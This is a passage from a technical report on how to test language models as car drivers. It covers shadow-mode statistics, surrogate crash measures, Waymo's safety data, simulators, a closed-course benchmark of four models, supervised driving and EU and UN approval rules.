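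Subtracting the false alarms doesn't work well either. If the testers measured the simulation's false-alarm rate on 10,000 clips known to be harmless, they would find about 100 false crashes, a rate of 1% with a 95% range of roughly 0.8% to 1.2%. Across the whole test, that range means roughly 800 to 1,200 false crashes, an uncertainty much larger than the 18 real ones. Having people check all 1,018 predicted crashes would help a good deal, but if they wrongly confirmed only 2% of the false ones, they would still add 20 crashes to the 18 real ones.

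The problem is worse for deaths. A single false prediction of a death in 10 million miles gives a death rate nine times that of US drivers.

Missed crashes distort the result in the other direction. With no false alarms and no predicted crashes in n miles, the upper limit on the true rate is 3/(sn) rather than 3/n. If the prediction catches half of the fatal crashes (s = 0.5), the required distance rises from 272 million miles to 545 million. Nobody can measure s directly, because that would require a set of crashes that the model really caused. Uncertainty about how other road users would have reacted affects both s and f, and can make them differ between models.

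### Hard braking and near misses

Because crashes are rare, some researchers count surrogate events, which are more common and thought to go along with crashes. These include hard braking and near misses, such as moments when the time to collision falls below one second. If a driver brakes hard once every 100 miles, testers would record 96 events in about 9,600 miles, enough to measure the rate to within 20%. Recording the same number of deaths would take 8.8 billion miles.

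To turn a surrogate into a crash rate, they need one more number:

crash rate = surrogate events per mile × crashes per surrogate event

Suppose people brake hard once every 100 miles and crash twice every million miles, which is one crash for every 5,000 hard stops. At that ratio, a model that brakes hard half as often would crash once every million miles. This estimate is right if the model brakes less because it detects hazards earlier, but if the reason is that it misses half the pedestrians, it will crash more than people do.

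The evidence linking hard braking to crashes is fairly good, but it comes from comparing roads. *From Lagging to Leading* (2026) detected hard braking from vehicle speed and smartphone sensors and compared it with police-reported crashes in California and Virginia. Stretches of road with more hard braking had significantly higher crash rates. The braking and crash data covered different periods, so the link applies mainly to things that change slowly, such as road layout. *Measuring Braking Behavior Using Vehicle Tracking and Camera-to-Satellite Homography Rectification* (2026) cites an earlier comparison at eight intersections with traffic lights, using four and a half years of rear-end crashes. It found a strong correlation between hard braking and crashes, particularly for braking more than 400 feet (about 120 metres) before the stop line.

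These results are useful for finding badly designed intersections, but they don't show that a driver who brakes hard twice as often crashes twice as often, let alone that a language model would crash as many times per hard stop as a person. That equivalence between model and person is doubtful because driverless cars already crash differently. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to sort the crash reports that US companies must file with NHTSA, and compared the mix of crash types with a national sample of human crashes. In rear-end crashes above a set severity, driverless cars were the striking vehicle about 12% as often as they were the struck one, while human drivers were in each role equally often. In sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, 65% of the driverless cars were stopped at impact, compared with 6% of human-driven ones.

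A stationary car doesn't brake hard, so counting hard stops would reveal little about crashes in which the car is stationary. Most of the driverless crashes in Jang's comparison involved Waymo's cars, and a car controlled by a language model might crash differently from both those cars and human drivers. A conversion factor based on human drivers could be badly wrong for both kinds of driverless car.

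A shadow test adds a measurement problem, because a fast human driver can force a cautious model to plan emergency stops that it would never have needed if it had been driving. Estimating the model's crashes from surrogate events depends on two conditions that a shadow test can't confirm: the log has to reflect what the model would have met while driving, and each event has to be about as likely to end in a crash as it is for the drivers who supplied the conversion factor.

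### Which miles count

The rule of three assumes that every mile is an equal and independent test. In a shadow test, many miles barely test the system, especially when careful drivers keep the car out of difficult situations. If a fleet drives 10 million miles but meets only 50 children running into the road, with no predicted crash in any of those encounters, the upper limit on the crash rate for that hazard is 3/50, or 6% per encounter. A rate that high would be alarming for a car in service, and another million quiet miles would hardly change the limit.

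As with Tesla's clips, the moments that triggers save can't give an error rate per mile by themselves. The rate also requires a count of miles, including only those on which the system would have recorded an error if one had occurred. If a remote model loses its connection on 10% of the distance, those miles don't count, and the rate doesn't apply to the roads where the connection dropped.

Repeated miles on the same roads are also weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose a model misreads the layout of one intersection in 1,000 and goes wrong there every time. A test van that crosses the same 100 intersections 10,000 times each makes a million crossings but has a 90% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰) of never meeting the fault. A fleet that crossed 3,000 different intersections once each would have a 95% chance of finding it. Customers' cars spread over a country are far better at finding such faults than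 a few test cars in one city. The team should report the number of different roads, drivers and weather conditions along with the miles.

Finally, the miles are split among versions of the model. If a team collects 5 million shadow miles a month and updates the model monthly, each version has at most 5 million miles. Even with perfect prediction and no predicted deaths, the upper limit for each version would be 60 deaths per 100 million miles, about 55 times the human rate. Combining a year of versions gives 60 million miles, but the result is an average over twelve models, most of which are no longer in use.

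Waymo pools its driverless miles this way. It argues that recent miles make up most of the total, that splitting them would weaken the statistics, and that researchers routinely group several manufacturers' versions of technologies such as automatic emergency braking. Pooling is reasonable for measuring how the service has affected safety so far, which Waymo says is its aim. It doesn't show that the newest release is safe, which the company assesses in a separate review.

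Pooling miles across versions is harder to justify with language models, because rewording the prompt can reverse a decision, as it did in *CARE Drive*. A new prompt should therefore count as a new version, as should a new length limit or new sampling settings.

Shadow testing lets a team reuse old miles to test a new version. Because the human's driving determines the input, the team can run an old recording through the new version and get the outputs it would have produced on that drive. This works only if the team kept the recordings, and a ring buffer will have deleted nearly all of them. The surviving clips show where the old version disagreed with the driver, so they may miss places where the new one would. Keeping a random 1% of all driving would give the team a representative sample for testing each version.

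If a new version gives the same answer as the old one 99.9% of the time, it still changes 1,000 decisions in a million. A handful of dangerous decisions among those could multiply the crash rate, so that level of agreement doesn't justify keeping the old results and skipping the rerun.

### What a driverless fleet can count

A fleet that drives itself has real crashes to count, so researchers don't have to predict them. In October 2023, Koopman (2023) estimated in *Autonomous Vehicle Policy Issues* that proving safety would take more than 100 million miles. At the time, companies had driven about 5 million miles each in San Francisco. Waymo has since passed Koopman's figure, and its latest results, announced in September 2026, cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June.

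The most detailed independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) began with 1,692 federal reports on automated vehicles from 2021 to 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They excluded those that happened off public roads, with the automation switched off, or without a real crash, which left 736. They judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported 159 of these to the police. Of those 159, 64 involved Waymo cars with no driver.

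| Study and outcome | Driverless crashes | Driverless rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Reduction (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, serious injury or death | 3 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (85% to 99%) |
| Waymo, airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% (77% to 85%) |
| Waymo, any reported injury | 183 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79% to 85%) |
| Teoh and colleagues, police-reportable crash | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% (60% to 75%) |
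| Teoh and colleagues, injury crash | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% (68% to 89%) |

The counts and ranges in Waymo's three rows are calculated from its published rates and reductions using the exact Poisson method. They leave out any uncertainty in the human rate, which is treated as exact.

Waymo's total is almost exactly the 272 million miles from the rule of three. That would show parity on deaths only if nobody had died in a crash involving its cars and the national rate were the right comparison for city streets. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately and says it hasn't driven enough miles to find a statistically significant difference. Its evidence on injuries is much stronger. Teoh and colleagues found nearly the same reduction using a different method, though they relied on Waymo's mileage and crash reports.

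The human rates are the weakest part of both comparisons. About a third of human injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for them. Without that adjustment, its 82% reduction would be about 74%. The human rate also depends on the area chosen. For San Francisco, Waymo uses 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, and Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. The adjustment for unreported crashes explains only a small part of the gap. Teoh and colleagues include Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most. The two studies also count Waymo's own minor injuries differently. For the city, Waymo reports a 90% reduction, and Teoh and colleagues report 76%.

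Empty cars make driverless crashes look milder, because nobody inside can be hurt. About half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes had no occupants. Jang calculated that empty vehicles account for about 42% of the difference in how often driverless and human crashes injure someone. Waymo replies that airbags deploy even in empty cars, and that airbag crashes have fallen by about as much as injury crashes. This is good evidence against the suggestion that empty cars explain most of the result.

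People also disagree about which human drivers to compare with. The average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* describes Koopman's view that the right comparison is a careful and competent driver, who would slow down at a chaotic school drop-off before any child ran out. No one has a crash rate for such drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive. Comparing with drivers of newer cars is easier. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles in which its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than the general population of drivers and 90% fewer than drivers of newer cars.

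Professional drivers might be a harder standard. Impact NYC reported that Waymo's cars have a higher rate of serious crashes than New York's for-hire fleet, but Miller (2026), who quotes the report, calls the claim wrong. Waymo's data include only about three serious crashes, so a comparison with any one group of drivers will be imprecise.

Nobody can repeat the exercise for most other fleets. *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (Axios, 2026) reports that companies must disclose crashes but not mileage, and that Waymo is unusual in publishing both. Waymo's record also provides little evidence about language models as drivers. Its vision-language model only gives hints to faster software, so these 271 million miles are evidence about the whole system. A model that chose the path itself would need its own mileage record.

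## How does shadow mode compare with simulation, closed courses and supervised driving?

A language model can build up its own driving record only by controlling a car, which can be a simulated car, a real car on a closed course, or a real car on public roads with a safety driver ready to take over. In all three settings, unlike in shadow mode, the model's decisions affect what happens next.

| | Shadow mode | Simulation | Closed course | Supervised road driving |
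|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real sensor data | Yes | No, or only as a starting point | Yes, but of staged scenes | Yes |
| Real consequences | No | Simulated only | Yes for the car's own motion, but the traffic is staged | Yes, until the safety driver steps in |
| Rare dangerous events | Only those the human driver meets | Any that engineers can model | Those a crew can stage safely | Only those the car meets |
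| Repeatability | Testers can rerun a clip but not the drive | Exact, apart from random variation in the model's answers | Good, within the limits of the crew's timing | Poor |
| Cost | Low per mile if customers do the driving | Low per run, but high to build and check | High per scenario | High per mile |
| Risk to the public | Very little beyond ordinary driving | None | None if the site is properly closed | Depends on the model and the safety driver |

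Supervised driving costs more than shadow mode largely because safety drivers must be paid, while customers in a shadow fleet are making their trips anyway. A safety driver who earns $30 an hour in a car averaging 25 miles an hour costs $1.20 a mile. At that rate, the 272 million miles needed to rule out a death rate above the US average would cost about $326 million in wages alone.

Besides cost, another reason to combine the methods is that shadow tests can reveal dangers nobody had thought of. A team may meet such a danger only once on public roads. Simulators and closed courses let the team repeat a danger as often as it likes, but someone has to think of the danger first, and a clip from a shadow test can supply the idea.

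### Simulators and generated worlds

In a closed-loop simulator, each command moves the simulated car, which changes the next camera image. Even a crude simulator can therefore expose a steady steering error that a shadow test with restarts would miss.

Many simulators can pause the traffic until the language model's next command arrives. If they do, a model that takes four seconds to answer will drive as though it answered instantly, which makes the result too favourable. The simulation should run in real time, or the software should hold back each answer by the delay measured in the car.

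Neural networks can now generate simulated streets, which engineers once had to build by hand. *The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) describes a simulator based on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general-purpose world model. Genie 3 learned from a very large collection of videos, so it can produce scenes that Waymo's cars have never recorded, including a tornado, an elephant in the road and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture. Waymo trained it further to produce both camera images and matching laser-scanner data. Engineers control a scene by changing the car's actions, the position of other road users and traffic lights, or a written description. They can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would have recorded.

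The simulator control most relevant to shadow testing changes the car's actions. Engineers can take a recorded drive in which the car yielded and test whether it could safely have gone first. Older methods rebuild the scene in 3D from the recording, and the images break down when the new route requires views the cameras never recorded. Waymo reports that its model fills in the missing parts and stays realistic, but acknowledges that quality is harder to maintain in longer simulations. It has built a more efficient version for long scenes.

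Anything missing from the recording has to be invented. If a van hid the pavement, the generated version may show a child behind it or nobody, and both are equally realistic. Zhang and colleagues found with other world models that a plausible future can differ from the one that would have followed on that drive. The announcement also gives no figure for how closely the driving software's behaviour in generated scenes matches its behaviour on real roads. A company needs that figure if it wants to use simulated miles as evidence of safety. An engineer looking for faults can do without it, because a bad reaction to an elephant is worth investigating even if the elephant moves oddly.

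### Measuring the gap to reality

How closely simulated images resemble real ones is a poor guide to how driving software will respond to them, although comparing the images is the easiest way to measure the gap. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, using ten image generators and 96 pairs of real and generated street scenes. They ran three existing networks on every pair: one that outputs a steering angle, one that marks where the car can drive and one that marks lane lines.

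The generator with the best-looking images scored 0.59 out of 1 for similarity to its target images. The drivable area that the network marked on its images overlapped by 38% with the area it marked on the real ones. Another generator visibly failed, scoring 0.25 for similarity, but its overlap was 58%. Testers who chose a simulator by eye would have picked the one on which this network behaved less realistically.

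Comparing outputs is better, but a network can give the same output for different reasons. A steering network might follow the lane markings in a real image and an odd edge in the sky of the generated one, yet output the same steering angle for both. Its success in simulation would then be weak evidence of how it would steer on a real road. Safaei and colleagues call it "mechanism parity" when the network relies on the same parts of the scene in both images.

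To find those parts, their software searches for a small change to the image that shifts the network's output by a set amount. The areas it has to change most are the ones that mattered most to the output. The software divides each image into a grid of 16 by 16 cells and calculates

D = (1/N) Σᵢ (Rᵢ − Sᵢ)²

where Rᵢ and Sᵢ are the importance of cell i in the real and simulated images, and N is the number of cells, 256. If the network relied on the same areas equally in both, D is zero.

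Safaei and colleagues checked the measure on a case where they knew the answer. They trained one copy of the steering network to read a small patch in the corner of the image and another copy to keep using the road. They then set the patch so that both copies agreed equally well with the original network, which meant that comparing outputs couldn't tell them apart. By the new measure, the copy that read the patch was 2.1 times as far from the original as the copy that used the road.

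Of the 2,880 combinations of network, generator and scene, 426 (14.8%) ranked well on appearance and output but badly on the evidence behind the output. These rankings are relative, so the 14.8% doesn't measure the share of simulated images that would mislead a tester. If appearance and output were unrelated to the underlying evidence, the same criteria would have picked out about 13.5%. Because the two figures are so close, a simulated scene that looks right and produces the right output gives almost no assurance that the network used the right evidence.

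The measure is still rough. When Safaei and colleagues located the important areas by a second method, the two methods agreed closely for the drivable-area network (a correlation of 0.87) but hardly at all for the steering and lane-line networks (0.13 and 0.11). They recommend the measure for flagging suspicious scenes and say that a good score does not prove safety. The study covered only still images and included no language model.

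The search requires access to the network's internal calculations, so testers can't use it on a model they reach only through a remote service. They could instead erase an object from the real and simulated versions of a scene, as Manalu and colleagues did with real recordings, and see whether the model's answer changes in both. A shadow test supplies the real version of each scene. If a team rebuilds 300 saved clips in its simulator and the language model brakes for the cyclist in the real clips but not in the simulated ones, the team knows it needs to improve the simulator before trusting its crash counts.

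### DrivingBench: four models on a cone course

A closed course uses real cameras, brakes and tyres, so there is no doubt about whether the images are realistic. The clearest recent example with general-purpose models is DrivingBench, a September 2026 test in which Ramabadran and colleagues had four models drive a Toyota Corolla around cones in an empty parking lot. The 127-metre lane had one left turn, two right turns and a finishing area to park in.

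Each model could request camera images, send a motion command or stop the car. A motion command set a direction, an amount of steering, a speed and a duration of 5 to 60 seconds. Each new command replaced the old one, and if none arrived in time, the car braked. Each model had up to three attempts in one conversation, and after a failure the researchers asked it to reflect on what had gone wrong.

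The table shows the furthest point each attempt reached, as a share of the course, and the median time between a motion command and the model's previous request to the car.

| Model | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Median time to a motion command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49% | 100% | Not needed | 4.9 s |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9% | 10% | 45% | 22.2 s |
| Grok 4.6 | 8% | 11% | 10% | 12.5 s |
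| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 6% | 5.4 s |

The other ten attempts ended when the person in the driver's seat, who kept a foot over the brake, stopped the car. The car hit nothing. GPT-5.6 Sol answered almost as fast as GPT-6 Astra but never got past the first turn, so responding quickly wasn't enough to succeed.

Eight of the 11 attempts ended at that turn. A diagonal line of cones marked the left edge of the lane, and the models repeatedly took the wrong side of it. Sol treated the cones' colours as showing which side was which. Two other attempts failed about halfway, both at the same bend. On its first attempt, Astra sped up on the straight before the bend, detected it too late and commanded full steering when there was no longer room to turn. On its third, Fable commanded only 30% steering, based on an image that was 20 seconds old.

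If a person had driven the course while the models ran in shadow mode, the wrong-side errors would have appeared in the log at once, because the driver would have turned left while the model planned to go straight on or cross the cones. Sol's logged reason mentioned the colours, so reviewers could have seen why it made the mistake. Fable's weak steering would have been visible too. Based on the study's steering measurements, a 30% command gives a turning radius of about 40 metres, while the Corolla could turn with a radius of about 16 metres. The delays would also have been in the log if it recorded the age of each image.

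Other failures appeared only because the models were in control. Fable and Grok never replaced a command before it ran out, so the car kept stopping while they worked out the next one. In Fable's second attempt, the car was moving only 15% of the time. Stopping also made the next turn harder, because the Corolla's steering responds only once the car is rolling. The wheel took about 4.0 seconds to complete most of a change from rest, compared with 1.9 seconds when the car was already moving. In a shadow test, the human driver would have kept the car rolling, so the models would never have had to start a turn from a standstill.

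The car also didn't follow the models' commands exactly. Sol once commanded a speed of 1 metre a second, and the car reached 2.8 before the attempt ended. On Grok's second attempt, the last command arrived 17 seconds after the last image, and the car rolled 7.4 metres in between. A shadow log would record the 17-second delay but not the 7.4-metre roll, which depended on Grok's own earlier commands.

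Giving the models control also revealed some abilities. On its first attempt, Astra swung up to 5.4 metres wide of the centre line and came back. After reflecting on its failure, it drove at 0.5 to 0.8 metres a second on its second attempt and asked for images 33 times instead of 13. Sol also identified its mistake correctly and said it would ignore the colours, but it failed in the same place again. A model's account of what it should do differently is therefore weak evidence of what it will do, and finding that out required letting the model try again.

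Sol and Grok never got past the first turn, so the results don't show how they would handle the rest of the course. In a shadow test, a person would have driven, and both would have received images of every bend. The person would have had to drive slowly, though, because Astra sent a command only about every ten seconds and would have sent about five if the person had finished the course in 50 seconds.

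The scores are less precise than they look. Ramabadran and colleagues counted progress only while the car was within 4 metres of the centre line. Astra's first attempt would have scored 17% instead of 49% with a 3-metre limit. Each model made all its attempts in one conversation, so the study has only one independent trial per model. The scores also exclude the refusals to drive during development. Because the lot was empty and the car never reached 11 km/h, the course tested whether the models could see a lane and steer along it in time, not whether they could drive safely among people.

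### Staged and virtual traffic

Other closed-course tests gave the language model a less demanding role. *A Hierarchical Test Platform for Vision Language Model (VLM)-Integrated Real-World Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes a Lexus fitted out so that researchers could swap different models in and out. In the case study, the car queried GPT-4 over a mobile network every three seconds. GPT-4 chose among manoeuvres such as following, yielding and overtaking, and adjusted how sharply the car responded, while conventional software did the driving. At 50 km/h the car would cover 42 metres between requests, which is acceptable for deciding whether to overtake but not for reacting to a pedestrian.

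The trials took place on a test track in Indiana and in a parking lot. A passenger's instruction could change how the car moved. For example, GPT-4 chose to overtake when told "The traffic is too slow". In a shadow test, GPT-4 could have made the same choice, but the passenger would have stayed behind the slow vehicle. Zhou and colleagues also point out that a crew can stage the same near-crash repeatedly with dummy pedestrians or remote-controlled vehicles and check whether the model decides correctly each time.

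The platform's design is sound, but no one has yet run the test it was designed for. In the published results, most of the software around GPT-4 took less than 20 milliseconds and always gave the correct output. Speech recognition took about 168 milliseconds and was right about 92% of the time. These times exclude GPT-4's own processing, and the results don't measure how safely the car drove.

In *Generalizing End-To-End Autonomous Driving In Real-World Environments Using Zero-Shot LLMs*, Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model improved real driving. They trained a small network to drive around a single traffic cone, then gave it more complicated layouts with other kinds of obstacles. A language model periodically processed the sensor data and gave the network high-level instructions. These instructions made the network better at handling obstacles it hadn't trained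 on, even though the language model had no special training for the task. Dong and colleagues note that most earlier studies either compared a language model's output with an expert's or let it drive only in simulation.

Staging traffic is slow, however. *The ultimate driving test for AI* (Urtasun, 2025) compares it to coordinating a film stunt. A single roadworks scene needs workers, cones and someone directing traffic, and the crew can never repeat it exactly. Urtasun runs Waabi, which develops self-driving trucks, and the article presents the company's alternative, which it calls mixed reality testing.

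A real truck drives on an empty track while an onboard simulator adds virtual road users to its camera and laser data. The driving software receives the altered data and controls the truck, so the truck has to brake if, for example, a virtual child runs out from behind a virtual parked car. The simulator then works out how the virtual road users respond. Urtasun reports that the whole process takes a few milliseconds. At 50 km/h, a truck travels 7 centimetres in 5 milliseconds, so the process adds very little to the delay being tested.

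Mixed reality suits slow language models particularly well. The truck keeps moving during a two-second delay, so testers don't have to estimate how the delay would affect its position. Its brakes, tyres and load are also real, and a failure hurts nobody.

The virtual child is still simulated, so the most important part of the scene still differs from reality. Urtasun says the result is realistic enough for the software to treat the mixed world as real, but gives no measurements, and Waabi has a commercial interest in the claim. A crew could easily check it by pulling a foam dummy across the track 20 times, repeating the runs with a virtual copy in the same position, and comparing when the truck starts to brake. If the software regularly braked earlier for the virtual dummy, perhaps because of a faint outline around it, the virtual tests would make the truck look safer than it is.

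### Driving with a safety driver

Supervised driving is the only one of these methods in which a model drives among people who haven't agreed to take part in a test, and it has to deal with their real reactions. If the model hesitates at a junction, for example, the driver behind may overtake. A model that crawls or stops for obstacles that aren't there will also hold up traffic.

In supervised driving, the model's actions have real consequences only until the safety driver steps in. If the safety driver brakes for a cyclist, nobody knows whether the model would have braked half a second later. This information is missing when it matters most, as it is from a shadow log. Teams then have to continue the scene in simulation, with the problems that brings. Counting interventions avoids simulation, but the count also depends on how nervous the safety driver is.

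Taking over is also harder than driving. A driver brakes on seeing a hazard, but a safety driver often waits to see whether the system will respond, because braking every time would spoil the test. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 40 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. A driver who reacts in one second and brakes at 6 m/s² stops after 30 metres. A safety driver who first waits one second for the system needs 44 metres, and the car hits the pedestrian at about 25 km/h.

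That example assumes the safety driver is watching. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night. The software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but failed to identify her as a pedestrian or predict her path. The safety driver was looking at a phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the driver's inattention was the probable cause and that Uber's poor oversight of its safety drivers had contributed.

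A distracted driver can also kill someone during a shadow test. But drivers in a shadow test have the ordinary reasons to watch the road, because they have no working automation to rely on and so aren't tempted to look away by a system that usually drives well.

The risk of a supervised test is roughly

crashes per mile = e × m

where e is how often per mile the model makes an error that would cause a crash, and m is the share of those errors that the safety driver fails to correct. If the model makes such an error every 1,000 miles and the safety driver misses one in 100, the car will crash about once every 100,000 miles. That is about five times the US rate of reported crashes that Kalra and Paddock used. To match that rate with the same safety driver, the model could make such an error no more than once every 5,300 miles.

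Better software doesn't reduce the risk as much as the formula implies, because m tends to rise as e falls. If the model needs correcting once every 10,000 miles, a safety driver averaging 25 miles an hour will go 400 hours, or ten working weeks, between errors. Few people would still be ready to brake within a second. Companies can shorten shifts, add a second person or use a camera to check where the driver is looking, but each raises the cost per mile.

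This is a good reason to run a shadow test before a supervised one. A shadow test can identify a model that would crash every 1,000 miles. Even if simulation wrongly predicted a crash once every 10,000 miles, the log would contain about ten real errors for each false alarm. A team that found this could keep the model from driving on public roads without having exposed anyone to it. The test can't reliably distinguish a model that would crash twice in a million miles from one that would crash four times, because at those rates false alarms far outnumber real errors.

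### A child steps out between parked cars

Suppose a child steps out 15 metres ahead of the test car on a street with cars parked along both sides. The language model has set the speed at 40 km/h and takes 0.6 seconds to output "brake". The car can slow at 6 m/s².

In a shadow test, a careful driver might already have slowed to 30 km/h because of the parked cars. The driver stops in time, and the log shows the model's late braking and its chosen speed of 40 km/h. Braking that late would have stopped the car about 4 metres short of the child from 30 km/h, but from 40 km/h the car would have hit the child at about 17 km/h. The shadow test records real images of the child and the model's response to them, but reviewers have to calculate the collision. They also have to notice that the important disagreement, over speed, came several seconds earlier, when no child was in sight. The fleet may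 also drive a very long way before it records such a scene.

In a simulator, a team can create the scene whenever it wants. In *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation*, Liu (2026) simulates a pedestrian crossing and varies the pedestrian's position and speed, how much of the pedestrian is hidden, and the car's speed. Five values for each would give the team 625 versions. For a child at 15 metres, the team would find that the car stops in time only below about 37 km/h. The simulated car would also arrive at the speed the model had chosen, so the team would not have to correct for a careful human driver's speed. The 37 km/h figure is reliable only if the model recognises a simulated child as quickly as a real one and the simulated brakes are accurate.

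A closed course can show how the real brakes perform. A crew pulls a foam dummy of a child out from between two parked cars to see whether the car stops in time. If the brakes take 0.2 seconds to build up pressure, a delay the simulation left out, the highest safe speed falls from 37 to about 34 km/h. The crew can repeat the run 20 times to measure how much the model's response time varies. The course can't easily reproduce the cues that would make the model slow down beforehand. An empty track with two parked cars has no school, other children or crossing guard, so a model that would be careful outside a school may drive faster here.

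In supervised driving, the model's choice of speed affects a real car on real streets. Nobody would stage a scene in which a child steps into the road, so the team has to watch how the model approaches streets where one might. If it drives past a school at 40 km/h, a good safety driver will slow the car long before anyone steps out. That intervention is useful evidence of the model's poor judgement, but because safety drivers step in early, the team will rarely see how the model brakes in an emergency.

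In a very similar situation, a Waymo car with nobody at the wheel struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, at drop-off time on 23 January 2026 (NHTSA, 2026). The child had run into the street from behind a double-parked SUV, and Waymo reported minor injuries. Waymo said the car braked from 17 to 6 mph before the impact, and that in its model a human driver would have hit the child at 14 mph (The Washington Times, 2026).

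The comparison with a human driver is about braking from the same situation. But impact speed also depends on how fast the car was going beforehand. For a given braking force and distance, the difference between the squares of the starting and final speeds is fixed:

17² − 6² = 253

A car that started braking at the same place would have stopped before reaching the child if it had been travelling at less than √253, or about 16 miles an hour. This is a rough estimate because Waymo's figures are rounded and the child was moving, but it suggests that driving slightly slower could have prevented the collision.

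NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough, given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. A shadow test can provide evidence on that question even when no child runs into the road. A fleet passes schools every morning, and on each pass the log can record both the speed the model would have chosen and the speed the human driver chose.

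## What do regulators and safety standards accept as evidence?

Under European rules, a manufacturer can't get a car approved with shadow-mode results alone, such as the speeds its model would have chosen outside schools. The approval authority has to carry out or watch tests in which the system drives. New UN rules call for simulation, track tests and road tests. Shadow results can support an application under both sets of rules, though neither appears to require them.

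### The EU's rules

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers fully automated vehicles that work in a predefined area, on a fixed route between two hubs, or as self-parking cars in car parks. Under its annex on assessing compliance, the manufacturer must open its validation results to inspection. These results can come from road tests, trials with real users "or any other testing appropriate for validation/verification". That wording is broad enough to include shadow mode and silent testing, although neither the articles nor the annex mentions them by name.

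In the regulation, "in-service monitoring" refers to evidence of how safely the approved system performs in the field. The manufacturer's periodic reports cover only driving with the system activated, and a collision is a "critical occurrence" only if the system was engaged at the time. A system in shadow mode is never engaged, so a serious error in its log doesn't count as a critical occurrence.

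"Open loop testing" comes closer, but the regulation defines it as a kind of virtual testing and gives recorded traffic as the example. Rerunning saved clips through a language model fits that definition, so the manufacturer would have to show that its replay software is credible. A live shadow test on a public road fits the definition less well.

Shadow recordings can also support the assumptions behind other tests. For example, a manufacturer whose simulations assume that cyclists never cross faster than 15 km/h must give evidence for that limit, and clips from a fleet could provide it.

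None of this replaces the physical tests, which include keeping in lane, avoiding pedestrians and responding to a vehicle that cuts in. For a cut-in, the car must avoid a collision if the time to collision is longer than

TTC = v/2β + ρ + τ/2

where v is the difference in speed, β is the braking, ρ is the time the system takes to start braking and τ is the time the brakes take to reach full force. For a car whose passengers wear seat belts, the regulation sets β at 6 m/s², ρ at 0.1 seconds and τ at 0.3 seconds. At a speed difference of 40 km/h, the limit is 1.18 seconds. The rule applies only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand.

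On the computer in Huang and colleagues' van, one vision-language model needed 0.58 seconds to answer. Such a model would need about 1.66 seconds if it started answering only when the other vehicle cut in. A shadow log showing delays like that would rule the model out for emergency braking, though faster software could do that job. Short delays wouldn't show that the car passes, because the log contains no information about the brakes.

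The manufacturer must also show that the system won't raise risk above that of manually driven vehicles, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. The regulation suggests a target of one death per 10 million hours of operation but allows other measures. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate directly would take about 30 million hours without a death while the system is in control.

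### The UN's rules

In June 2026 the UN's vehicle-regulation forum approved two sets of rules with the same technical requirements. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 entered the UN's registry on 24 June, with votes from Britain, China, the EU and the United States, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page of UN session reports. UN Regulation No. 185 isn't in force yet. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the text on 30 July, and it will fail only if more than a fifth of them object within six months.

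A vehicle approval authority reviews the safety case under the UN Regulation, and a designated assessor reviews it under the Global Technical Regulation, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). UN News (2026) adds that manufacturers need an audited safety management system, an organised way to find and deal with hazards throughout the driving system's life. The table lists the main kinds of evidence and suggests how a shadow test could contribute to each.

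| Evidence | What it can establish | Possible use of shadow results |
|---|---|---|
| Audit and safety case | Whether the company finds and fixes hazards, and whether its argument holds together | Records of errors found silently, with the fixes |
| Simulation | How the system handles many versions of a scene | Real clips to build scenes from and to check the simulator against |
| Track tests | How the real car responds in staged scenes | Ideas for scenes to stage |
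| Road tests | How the system drives in real traffic | Choosing routes and finding faults beforehand |
| In-service monitoring | How the released system performs | Testing a new version beside the approved one |

This mixture suits shadow testing better than a fixed pass/fail test would. The working group's Japanese co-chair told the UN forum in March that the rules rely less on strict pass/fail criteria than on the management system, the safety case and monitoring (GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026)). A company can therefore submit evidence that has no passing threshold, provided it explains what the evidence supports.

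It is less clear whether a live shadow test could count as a road test. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarizes the proposal for the Global Technical Regulation, and the summary lists "virtual, track, and real-world testing" but doesn't mention shadow mode. An assessor could reasonably refuse to count a shadow test because the system isn't driving, even though the test takes place in the real world. A guidance document could settle the point, and the forum may adopt one in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

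Although nobody can repeat a shadow drive exactly, an assessor can check its results by rerunning a random sample of its clips on the same version of the model and comparing the answers with the log. Because a language model's answers can vary, the assessor would need to run each clip many times. This is an advantage under the approach SAE International proposed in April 2026, in which assessors use their own tests to check the accuracy of the manufacturer's, except for road tests that nobody can repeat exactly (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026)).

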